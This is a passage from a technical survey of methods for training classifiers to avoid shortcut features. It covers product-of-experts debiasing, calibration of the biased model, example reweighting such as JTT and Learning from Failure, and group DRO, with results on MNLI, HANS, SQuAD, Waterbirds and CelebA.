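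= p(y | r) × p(s | y)  (independence)

∝ p(y | r) × p(y | s) / p(y)  (Bayes' rule again)

Ordinary training is meant to estimate the left-hand side, and the biased model estimates p(y | s). The target is p(y | r), the prediction from everything except the shortcut. Training a model for this directly is usually impossible because nobody can remove the shortcut from the input. But if the biased model supplies p(y | s) and the product fits the training data, the second model has to supply the remaining factor.

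For example, suppose two labels are equally common, the shortcut alone gives label 1 a probability of 90%, and the rest of the input alone gives label 2 a probability of 70%. The odds for label 1 are 9 to 1 from the shortcut and 3 to 7 from the rest, which multiply to 27 to 7, or 79%. A model trained ordinarily on enough data would therefore answer label 1. A second model trained in a product with an accurate biased model would learn only the odds of 3 to 7 and answer label 2.

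Clark et al. leave out the factor p(y). Omitting it makes no difference on MNLI, where the labels are about equally common. On a dataset such as Waterbirds, where 77% of the training images show landbirds, omitting it would make the debiased model predict as if both labels were equally common.

The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. It fails if something else in the input indicates whether the shortcut can be trusted in a particular case, and Clark et al. designed an experiment to show the effect of this failure.

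### Tests with leaked labels

He et al. first tested their method with an artificial shortcut whose strength they could control. They put the name of a label and the word "and" in front of each SNLI hypothesis. The label was correct for a chosen share of the training examples and random for the rest, and it was always random in testing. They used the hypothesis-only model as the biased model.

With ordinary training, a small share of leaked labels did little harm to accuracy. Accuracy fell once the share passed about 60%, and at 90% it was about 20 points lower than with no leaked labels. With DRiFt, the largest drop was about 5 points. But DRiFt started from a lower accuracy because the hypothesis-only model had also captured legitimate information.

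For comparison, He et al. considered a biased model given only the leaked label. It would predict the leaking examples perfectly and guess on the rest, so DRiFt would be equivalent to deleting the leaking examples and training normally on the others. Training this way did better than ordinary training at every leak rate, but accuracy still fell at high leak rates because few examples were left to learn from.

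The method fails if every example leaks its label. The biased model is then always right, so the second model receives no gradient and its test predictions are random guesses. Ordinary training also fails, because nothing in the data distinguishes the leaked label from the real task. He et al. conclude that only more information would help, such as newly collected or altered examples.

Sanh et al. repeated the test on 20,000 MNLI examples with TinyBERT as the biased model, so they didn't need to know where the leak was. The product of experts was again more accurate than ordinary training when most examples leaked their label, but its accuracy also fell as the share of leaking examples approached 100%.

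### DRiFt on word overlap

He et al. then debiased BERT on MNLI with each of their three biased models and tested it on HANS. The table gives F1 scores for recognising non-entailment, with one column for each of the three versions of the overlap cue.

| Biased model | MNLI accuracy | Any order | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
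| Hypothesis only | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Bag of words | 82.1% | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Handcrafted features | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

F1 scores for entailment rose too, so the debiased models weren't just predicting non-entailment more often. Debiasing with the handcrafted model, which was designed to capture word overlap, gave the best results on the two harder kinds of pair but also reduced accuracy on MNLI the most.

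It is puzzling that debiasing with the hypothesis-only model produced the highest score in the first HANS column, since that model can't detect overlap. Chance may explain part of this, because HANS results vary a lot between training runs. Over six ordinary training runs by Sanh et al., BERT's accuracy on the pairs where the overlap rule fails had a standard deviation of 6.2 points.

Deleting every training example that the biased model gets right works much worse than combining predictions. With the handcrafted model, deletion reduced BERT's MNLI accuracy to 51.7%, and its F1 score for entailment on HANS was 10 or lower for every kind of sentence pair. BERT had largely stopped predicting entailment for sentences that share words.

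The gains from DRiFt were smaller on a different challenge test set, made by adding phrases such as "and false is not true" to MNLI sentences. The added negation misleads models into predicting a label other than entailment. BERT's F1 score for entailment was 2.4 after ordinary training and between 4.3 and 17.9 after debiasing. He et al. suggest that the odd phrases also disturb the models in ways that correcting for a shortcut wouldn't fix.

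Weaker models lost more accuracy on MNLI, as they had on SNLI. With the handcrafted biased model, BERT lost 2.8 points, while two older networks lost 9.2 and 13.4.

### When the second model over-corrects

Clark and colleagues added artificial shortcuts to MNLI in three ways. In the "Indicator" test, a symbol at the start of the hypothesis matches the correct label 80% of the time. In "Excluder", the symbol matches the correct label only 3% of the time, so a model can use it to rule out one of the three labels.

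The "Dependent" test violates the independence assumption. In 80% of the training examples, the opening symbol indicates the correct label with 90% probability, and a "0" at the end of the hypothesis marks the symbol as reliable. In the other 20%, the opening symbol is random and the hypothesis ends in "1". The biased model receives only the opening symbol, while the second model receives the full input.

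The table gives accuracy on test data where the opening symbol is random. The last row is an upper limit because the opening symbol was random in training too.

| | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Learned weight | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Learned weight with entropy penalty | 76.8% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
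| Trained without the shortcut | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The product of experts recovered most of the lost accuracy in the first two tests but less in the third. When the final symbol was "1", the debiased model gave the label named by the opening symbol an average probability of 22.5%. The average should have been 33%, because the opening symbol was random in these cases.

This happens because the biased model has no access to the final symbol. The opening symbol indicates the correct label in about 79% of the training set, so the biased model gives the indicated label a probability of about 79% whether or not the symbol is reliable. That is far too high for examples ending in "1", and the second model can reduce the loss by lowering its own probability for that label. If it had no other evidence, it would have to go down to about 6% for the product to give every label equal probability.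 The two errors cancel during training, but once the biased model is removed, the second model's error remains, and it gives too little probability to the label that the shortcut suggests.

The same thing could happen with real shortcuts whenever the full input shows that a shortcut is unreliable in a particular case. Test scores may not reveal it, because a model that avoids the shortcut's answer scores well on data where the shortcut is usually wrong, even if it hasn't learned the task.

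### A learned weight on the biased model

Clark et al. address this by letting the second model decide how much the biased model counts for each example. The combined prediction becomes

c_k ∝ p_k × b_k^g(x)

where g(x) is a non-negative number that the second model computes from its internal representation of the input. At g = 0 the biased model has no effect, at g = 1 the formula is the ordinary product, and above 1 the biased model counts for more. They call this method learned-mixin.

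It worked as intended in the Dependent test. The average of g was 0.00 when the opening symbol was random and 1.91 when it was reliable. When the symbol was random, the debiased model gave the label it named an average probability of 34.5%, close to the correct 33%.

But the learned weight creates a way around the debiasing. The second model can set g to zero for every example and learn the shortcut itself, which fits the training data just as well. To prevent this, Clark et al. add a penalty to the loss,

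λ × H(softmax(g(x) log b)),

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the labels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the biased prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the entropy is 1.10 at g = 0, 0.39 at g = 1 and 0.04 at g = 2. The penalty therefore makes it costly to ignore the biased model.

#### Results on HANS

For HANS, Clark et al. gave the biased model features that describe word overlap. The table shows the results for BERT, averaged over eight runs.

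| | MNLI | HANS, rule right | HANS, rule wrong | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 98.4% | 26.4% | 62.4% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 64.7% | 71.2% | 67.9% |
| Learned weight | 84.3% | 98.1% | 29.9% | 64.0% |
| Learned weight with entropy penalty | 84.0% | 96.1% | 36.2% | 66.2% |

Accuracy rose by 45 points where the rule is wrong and fell by 34 points where it is right. Much of this change came from the model predicting entailment less often, so the overall gain of 5.5 points is a better measure than the 45-point gain of how much the model improved at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The learned weight changed the model's behaviour much less, even with the penalty. A simpler baseline that gives examples different weights reached 69.2% overall, better than any of the combinations.

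#### Results on Adversarial SQuAD

SQuAD is a reading test in which a model answers a question by selecting words from a passage. A common shortcut is to look for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Adversarial SQuAD exploits this by adding a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the added sentence might name somebody who was 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

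The biased model scored each sentence by the words it shared with the question, giving rare words more weight. A filtered version ignored pronouns and numbers, because the added sentences never repeat those from the question. This tailors it to how the test set was built. The table lists F1 scores, which here give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| | Adversarial, filtered | Original, filtered | Adversarial, unfiltered | Original, unfiltered |
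|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.5 | 80.6 | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Product of experts | 47.2 | 78.6 | 44.4 | 78.2 |
| Learned weight | 42.3 | 80.4 | 42.0 | 80.5 |
| Learned weight with entropy penalty | 51.8 | 75.9 | 48.3 | 74.1 |

Without the penalty, the learned weight g did not help. With the filtered biased model, g averaged 0.13, so the biased model had little influence on the second model. The penalty raised the average to 5.16 and produced the largest gain, 9.3 points, but lowered the score on the original test by 4.7 points.

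These figures for the penalty are optimistic, because Clark et al. chose its strength using results on the challenge test sets. They call this an important caveat, but they had no other data in which the shortcut changed in a similar way. The choice matters a lot, since the selected strengths ranged from 0.005 in some of the synthetic tests to 2.0 on SQuAD. The plain product has no such setting, so its smaller gains don't have this problem.

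In another experiment, they trained the model on trivia questions that weren't about places, then tested it on ones that were. The biased model's only input was whether each word was part of the name of a person, a place or something else. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 41.2% to 44.4% with the product and 47.8% with the learned weight and penalty. Debiasing doesn't always lower accuracy on the ordinary test questions, where the product scored 60.0% and ordinary training scored 59.3%.

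### Why accuracy falls on the original test set

Debiasing usually lowers accuracy on the original test set, and some of the loss is unavoidable. The shortcut still works on that test set, so a model that stops using it loses correct answers that it was getting for the wrong reason.

The rest of the loss in accuracy occurs because examples that the biased model predicts well produce little gradient, even if they could have taught the second model something about the real task. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found in *Mind the Trade-off* that a product-of-experts model lost accuracy on MNLI mostly on such examples. Putting the biased model back for testing restored the original accuracy but also brought back the failures on HANS.

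Sanh et al. tried a compromise, adding 0.3 times the second model's ordinary loss to the loss of the product. MNLI accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.3%, still below the 84.5% from ordinary training. On HANS, accuracy fell from 56.4% to 41.4% on examples where the overlap rule is wrong and rose from 81.1% to 94.5% on examples where it is right, so overall accuracy barely changed. On SQuAD, the compromise did better than the plain product on both the original and adversarial tests. Sanh et al. suspect that TinyBERT had learned useful things about SQuAD that the second model shouldn't have been discouraged from learning.

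### Calibrating the biased model

The product depends on the biased model's exact probabilities as well as on which label it prefers. Suppose two labels are equally common and the shortcut is right 80% of the time. For some input, the shortcut favours label 1, and the rest of the evidence alone gives label 1 a probability of 60%. The combined odds in the training data are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1. If the biased model correctly gives label 1 a probability of 80%, the second model learns the remaining odds of 1.5 to 1. If the biased model is overconfident and gives it 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the second model has to learn odds of 6 to 19. It then gives label 1 a probability of only 24% and answers wrongly, although all the evidence favours label 1.

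In *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove two general results about such errors. First, once the gap between the biased model's probabilities and the true frequencies passes a certain threshold, widening it makes the debiased model less likely to give the answer that the non-shortcut features support. Second, the debiased model departs from the best answer for the original data exactly when the biased model gives that answer a higher probability than the full input justifies. Reducing overconfidence can therefore help on both test sets.

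They add a calibration step between the two training stages. Temperature scaling divides all of the biased model's logits by one number, chosen to make its probabilities fit the data. This changes the model's confidence but never the label it ranks highest. Dirichlet calibration is more flexible and applies a fitted linear formula to the labels' log-probabilities.

The table shows the effect on a product of experts with BERT, averaged over five runs. The biased model used word-overlap features.

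| | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 61.2% |
| Product of experts | 82.8% | 68.1% |
| With temperature scaling | 83.9% | 69.1% |
| With Dirichlet calibration | 84.1% | 70.7% |

Calibration recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost on MNLI. The gain on HANS is less certain because the standard deviation between runs was as high as 3.4 points. However, most other combinations of biased model and debiasing method also improved on their challenge test sets.

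When the biased model was given only the hypothesis, calibration slightly lowered MNLI accuracy, from 83.2% to 82.7% with the Dirichlet method. The theory predicts a small loss here, because that model had been underconfident and calibration made it more confident. Calibration also lowered the learned-weight method's accuracy on HANS from 65.5% to 62.7%. The theory doesn't cover that method, because the second model can rescale the biased predictions itself. On images, Xiong and colleagues found no consistent benefit from calibration.

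### Using group frequencies

Sensible probabilities can also come from label frequencies. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, use a biased model only to guess each example's shortcut value, such as the background of a bird picture. They estimate how common each group is and add the logarithm of its frequency to the second model's logits during training.

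For a Waterbirds picture with a land background, for instance, the sizes of the two groups give "landbird" a log-odds advantage of ln(3,498/56) ≈ 4.1 over "waterbird". In training, the second model has to overcome this advantage using other evidence to classify a waterbird over land correctly, but the advantage is absent at test time.

This is still a product of experts. For a given background, group frequencies are proportional to label frequencies, so the correction is equivalent to a biased model that predicts each label's frequency for that background. Liu, Zhang et al. show that if every example has exactly one shortcut value and the frequencies are correct, minimising the corrected loss maximises the unweighted average of the groups' accuracies.

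They estimated the frequencies using a biased model trained with generalised cross-entropy. Their method reached 90.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. This nearly matched Sagawa et al.'s method, which uses real group labels. Part of the gain came from an additional step that blends bias-conflicting images with bias-aligned images of the same class. They tested the correction and the blending separately on the face dataset BFFHQ. Accuracy on bias-conflicting images was 56.9% with neither, 63.2% with blending alone, 66.5% with the correction alone and 69.7% with both. Nam et al.'s weighting scored 62.2% on the same images.

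The method requires knowing which shortcut value goes with which label. The simplest version assumes a one-to-one match, which suits Waterbirds but not the negation shortcut in MNLI. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) builds the same correction into a classifier that predicts groups and then combines the groups belonging to each label.

### Lowering confidence instead of withholding examples

Utama and colleagues take a different approach to the wasted data. They keep every example in training but teach the second model to be less confident where the shortcut works. A "teacher" model, trained in the ordinary way, first gives each example label probabilities t_k. Let β be the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label. The second model then learns to reproduce the softened probabilities

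t_k^(1−β) / Σ_j t_j^(1−β)

Suppose the teacher gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and label 1 is correct. If β is 0.05, the target is about (0.89, 0.06, 0.06), almost unchanged. If β is 0.9, the target is about (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). The second model still learns that label 1 is the best answer, but confidence based on the shortcut no longer reduces its loss.

BERT kept its accuracy of 84.3% on MNLI, while its accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%. A product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost accuracy on MNLI. Training on the teacher's unmodified probabilities raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%, so not all of the gain came from the biased model. This suggests that softer targets help in general.

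The method did poorly when the shortcut was very strong. Utama et al. trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions on Quora, where word overlap alone gives the right answer for almost 80% of the training pairs. They tested it on PAWS, whose question pairs share nearly all their words but usually differ in meaning.

| | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates | Quora, duplicates | Quora, non-duplicates |
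|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.9% | 9.8% | 88.4% | 92.5% |
| Product of experts | 71.0% | 49.9% | 80.8% | 93.5% |
| Lowered confidence | 91.0% | 19.8% | 85.0% | 91.5% |

The biased model assigned the correct answer a probability above 80% on 53% of the Quora pairs, compared with 12% of MNLI examples. Most of the softened targets were therefore close to uniform, and the second model learned little from them. The product of experts corrected for the shortcut more strongly, but its accuracy on non-duplicates in PAWS was still about chance.

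### Introducing the correction gradually

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, also trace the lost accuracy to examples that drop out of training. In an earlier method of theirs, the second model's target for the correct label was one minus the biased model's probability for it. When that probability is close to 1, the target is close to 0 and the example has almost no effect on training. They call this bias over-estimation.

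Their new version phases the correction in. If the biased model gives the correct label the probability b and the second model gives it p, the loss is

−(1 − λ_t b) × log p,

where λ_t rises from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. An example with b = 0.95 therefore starts with its full influence and ends with 5% of it. The second model can learn from all the data early on and concentrate on the exceptions later. In this form the method no longer multiplies predictions and amounts to giving each example a weight that changes during training.

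Han et al. tested both versions on handwritten digits in which the background colour matched the digit in 99.9% of training images. The biased model could detect only colour and fine texture.

| | Colour unrelated to digit | Colour matches as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.4% | 99.8% |
| Full correction from the start | 70.8% | 86.8% |
| Correction phased in | 70.7% | 99.3% |

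Phasing in the correction restored almost all the accuracy lost on the original kind of data, without reducing the gain in accuracy with unrelated colours. A constant λ of 0.95 also restored accuracy on the original kind of data, to nearly 100%, but accuracy with unrelated colours was about 8 points lower than with a constant λ of 1. Letting the bias-aligned examples keep even a small influence seems to be enough to prevent the loss of accuracy on the original kind of data.

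When the shortcut was slightly weaker, with colour matching the digit in 99.5% of training images, the gradual version was somewhat less robust than the full correction. Its accuracy on images whose colour was unrelated to the digit was 84.9%, compared with 91.8% for the full correction and 58.0% for ordinary training.

On Adversarial SQuAD, Han and colleagues used a biased model that had the same design as the second model and was built without knowledge of the shortcut. The F1 score rose only from 46.6 to 48.4. They say the gain was small because the biased model had hardly captured the shortcut.

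## Compensating by giving examples different weights

A biased model can also guide training without being part of a combined prediction. In this approach, its output only determines how much each training example counts. The debiased model minimises the weighted loss

Σ_i w_i ℓ_i

where ℓ_i is its cross-entropy loss on example i, and the weight w_i is larger for examples that the biased model gets wrong.

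### Dropping the examples the biased model gets right

The most drastic scheme sets w_i = 0 if the biased model classifies example i correctly and w_i = 1 if it doesn't. On Waterbirds, a perfect biased model would leave only the 240 bias-conflicting training images. In these images the background still predicts the label perfectly, but it predicts the opposite label, so the debiased model can learn this shortcut instead. This probably explains why BERT largely stopped predicting entailment for sentences with shared words when He et al. deleted examples this way.

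A gentler version uses w_i = 1 − b_i, where b_i is the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label. Clark et al. used this weight for the baseline that did best on HANS overall. Suppose a biased model on Waterbirds always gives 95% probability to the bird type that matches the background. The total weight is then 4,555 × 0.05 ≈ 228 for the bias-aligned images and 240 × 0.95 = 228 for the bias-conflicting ones. The totals balance because the model's confidence matches the shortcut's success rate. If the model were overconfident and gave 99%, the totals would be 46 and 238, and the reversed shortcut would return.

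Another option is to drop most of the bias-aligned examples but keep some. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, train a biased model and a second model in a product of experts, but use them only to score the training examples. One score is the biased model's average loss on the example over all epochs. The other is the second model's average loss, which measures how hard the example is without the shortcut. A clustering algorithm identifies the examples where the biased model's loss is high, and they select these first. They fill the remaining places with bias-aligned examples of varying difficulty, then train a new model on the selection in the ordinary way.

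The selection keeps 10% of the data. On Waterbirds that is about 480 images, so even if all 240 exceptions are among them, half of the selection is still bias-aligned. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and all rows weight the classes equally.

| | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training data | 81.2% | 56.6% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 51.1% |
| Selected 10% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 84.3% |
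| Random 10%, balanced using group labels | 92.7% | 71.7% | 84.0% |

The selection did about as well as one made with group labels. Its lead on the digits is uncertain because the balanced random selection had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

### The relative-difficulty weight

Nam and colleagues keep every example and compare the two models' losses. With ℓ_B for the biased model's loss and ℓ_D for the debiased model's, the weight is

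w = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D).

An example's weight is 0.75 if the biased model's loss is 3.0 and the debiased model's loss is 1.0. For a bias-aligned example with losses of 0.1 and 0.9, the weight is 0.1. At each iteration, both models take a gradient step on the same small batch of examples, the biased model using generalised cross-entropy and the debiased model using the weighted loss.

The weight of an exception goes up as the debiased model learns it. If the debiased loss in the first example falls from 1.0 to 0.1, the weight rises from 0.75 to 0.97. This stops the exceptions from losing influence later in training, as long as the biased model keeps getting them wrong.

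The table shows accuracy on Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, when colour and digit are unrelated in the test images. Group DRO is Sagawa et al.'s worst-group training method, which here uses annotations of each image's colour.

| Bias-aligned share of training images | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.6% | 62.3% | 50.3% | 35.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 85.4% | 80.5% | 74.0% | 63.4% |
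| Group DRO | 84.5% | 76.3% | 71.3% | 59.7% |

The gain grows with the strength of the shortcut, from 8 points to 28. Later comparisons are less favourable. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) lists 61.9% and 52.5% for Learning from Failure in the last two columns, using figures from Liu, Zhang et al.'s logit-correction paper. Ordinary training scores about the same in these later figures as in the original paper, so Learning from Failure itself seems to be sensitive to the details of training.

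A reviewer of the paper by Nam and colleagues asked whether the method has to lose accuracy on bias-aligned examples to gain it on the others. The method did lose accuracy on bias-aligned digits. When 99% of the digits were bias-aligned, the published averages imply that accuracy on digits in their usual colour fell from almost 100% to about 72%.

Nam and colleagues tested their method on real photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which gender correlates with hair colour and make-up. For classifying hair colour, accuracy on bias-conflicting portraits rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to the 83.4% of group DRO. Judging by the averages, accuracy on bias-aligned portraits barely fell. For recognising heavy make-up, accuracy on bias-conflicting portraits rose only from 33.8% to 45.5%, compared with 50.2% for group DRO.

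### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues replace the continuously changing weights with a single list of errors. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) has four steps.

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for T epochs.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set E.
3. Make a new training set that contains each example in E λ times and every other example once.
4. Train the final model on this set in the ordinary way.

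The final model therefore minimises

λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ_i + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ_i.

The best settings were T = 60 epochs and a factor of λ = 100 on Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 on two text datasets, MNLI and CivilComments.

CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Of the comments that mention a demographic identity, such as "Muslim" or "female", 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. The test uses 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. In CelebA, the task is to classify hair as blond or non-blond. Blond men are the smallest of its four groups, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

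The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO, with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
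| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 95% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO on CivilComments, but only 48% on MNLI.

These gains depend on a weak baseline. When Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method, ordinary training and JTT scored about the same on Waterbirds (85.5% and 85.6%). Ordinary training did better on CelebA (79.7% against 75.6%), although JTT's results there varied a lot between runs. JTT kept a sizeable lead only on CivilComments (67.8% against 61.3%).

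### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues used the group labels, which JTT doesn't see in training, to check which examples the first model had flagged. On Waterbirds, the worst group is waterbirds over land. The error set contained 49 of the 56 images in this group, a recall of 87.5%. The group made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the error set (its precision), which implies that the error set had about 257 images.

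Repeating these images 100 times gives the worst group 49 × 100 + 7 = 4,907 of roughly 30,300 examples, or 16%. The table shows the same calculation for the other groups, using the rates at which Liu and colleagues found them in the error set.

| | Training images | In the error set (approx.) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Landbird over water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
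| Waterbird over water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbird over land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |

More than half of the pictures the first model misclassifies show waterbirds over water, which are bias-aligned, so its errors are an unreliable guide to the exceptions. Repeating these pictures still weakens the shortcut. Waterbirds appear in 85% of pictures with water and 2% of pictures with land before the repetition, and in about 67% and 56% afterwards.

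The bias-aligned errors are also useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds over water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They suggest that these images help because waterbirds are rare overall, making up 23% of the training set. JTT thus corrects the imbalance between classes as well as the one between backgrounds.

On the other datasets, class imbalance explains even more of the error set. Only 24% of the women in CelebA are blond, so a model that used only gender would predict "not blond" for everyone and misclassify all blond people. This fits the actual error set, which is about three quarters blond women and only 9.4% blond men, the worst group. On CivilComments, nearly all the examples in the error set are toxic comments, whichever identity they mention. Repeating them six times raises the toxic share from 11% to a little over 40%, which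 is close to balancing the two classes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

On MNLI, the first model's errors contain little information about the shortcut. The worst group is neutral pairs with a negation word, which make up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the error set. Weighting the error set by a factor of 6 raises their share only to about 1.7%, which may be why JTT improved results less on MNLI than on other datasets.

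In another test on Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues replaced each error-set image with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 86.0%. They conclude that the mix of groups matters, not the particular images. The test is weak for waterbirds over land, because the error set already contains almost the entire group, leaving few other images to swap in. It is more informative for the larger groups.

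### One model or two

Another reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper asked why the method needs a second network, when a network's own confidence could supply the weights. An existing method, CVaR (conditional value at risk) DRO, works much like this. It trains one model to minimise the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest current loss. With α = 0.2 on Waterbirds, each update targets the 20% of images with the highest loss.

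Liu and colleagues found that this worked much worse than JTT. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, the set of hardest images kept changing. Images of waterbirds over land made up between 1% and 10% of the set, which at times contained only about 20% of all such images. A likely reason is that images leave the set and lose their extra weight once the model learns them, then return when the model gets them wrong again.

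To test whether the changing set was to blame, Liu and colleagues altered JTT to replace the error set with the final model's own errors at regular intervals. Replacing it every 10 or 20 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1% and 72.1%. Replacing it every 30 or 50 epochs gave 86.8% and 88.6%, slightly better than never replacing it. The error set can therefore change during training without lowering accuracy, as long as it doesn't change too often.

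### Group DRO

With group labels, nobody has to guess which examples are exceptions. The obvious approach is to weight each group by the inverse of its size, so that all groups count equally. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max_g (average loss in group g).

Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight that changes during training. Each time they process an example from a group, they multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), then rescale all weights to sum to one. With a step size η of 0.01, 100 updates multiply a group's weight by 7.4 before rescaling if its loss stays at 2, but only by 1.1 if its loss stays at 0.1. The group with the highest loss soon dominates training, until its loss falls and another group takes its place.

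The table compares the worst-group accuracy of the two approaches.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Weighting by inverse group size | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Groups of equal weight aren't equally hard to learn. On MNLI, inverse weighting seems to have overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, some set of fixed weights always leads to the group DRO solution. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. The paper gives a non-convex example with two data points where the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but any fixed weighting leads to 1.0.

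### Why weights can lose their effect

A large network can fit every training example. Once every ℓ_i is zero, the weighted sum and the loss of the worst group are both zero, whatever the weights are. An example with weight 100 that the network classifies correctly with 99.99% confidence has a weighted gradient of only 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 at the correct label's logit. The weights affect the order in which the network learns the examples, but once it has memorised the exceptions, it can lower the loss without giving up the shortcut.

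Sagawa and colleagues showed this by running group DRO with standard settings until the networks fitted the training data. On CelebA, group DRO did no better than ordinary training. They then prevented a perfect fit in two ways, by stopping training early and by using a much stronger L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

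| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions made ordinary training worse. A network that can't fit every training example will make some errors, and errors in small groups add little to the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training reached only 35.7% accuracy on the worst group's training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. JTT's best settings on Waterbirds included an equally strong penalty, so its results also depend on preventing a perfect fit.

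Even then, accuracy on small groups is lower for new images than for training images. With group DRO and the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds over land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds over land, so the algorithm gives the smaller group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

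### Balancing the groups

Discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest one avoids the problem of vanishing weights. The shortcut then no longer predicts the label in the training set, so it doesn't help the network even if the network fits the data perfectly. On Waterbirds this means training on four groups of 56 images, or 224 of the 4,795.

Idrissi and colleagues compared this subsampling with drawing examples from the full data so that each group, or only each class, appears equally often. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

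| | Group labels for training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | no | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Classes drawn equally often | no | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Groups drawn equally often | yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Groups cut to equal size | yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
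| Group DRO | yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Balancing the classes needs neither a biased model nor group labels, yet it did at least as well as JTT on three datasets and nearly as well on CivilComments. One would expect this if much of JTT's benefit comes from repeating rare classes. Among the methods that use group labels, group DRO clearly leads only on MNLI.

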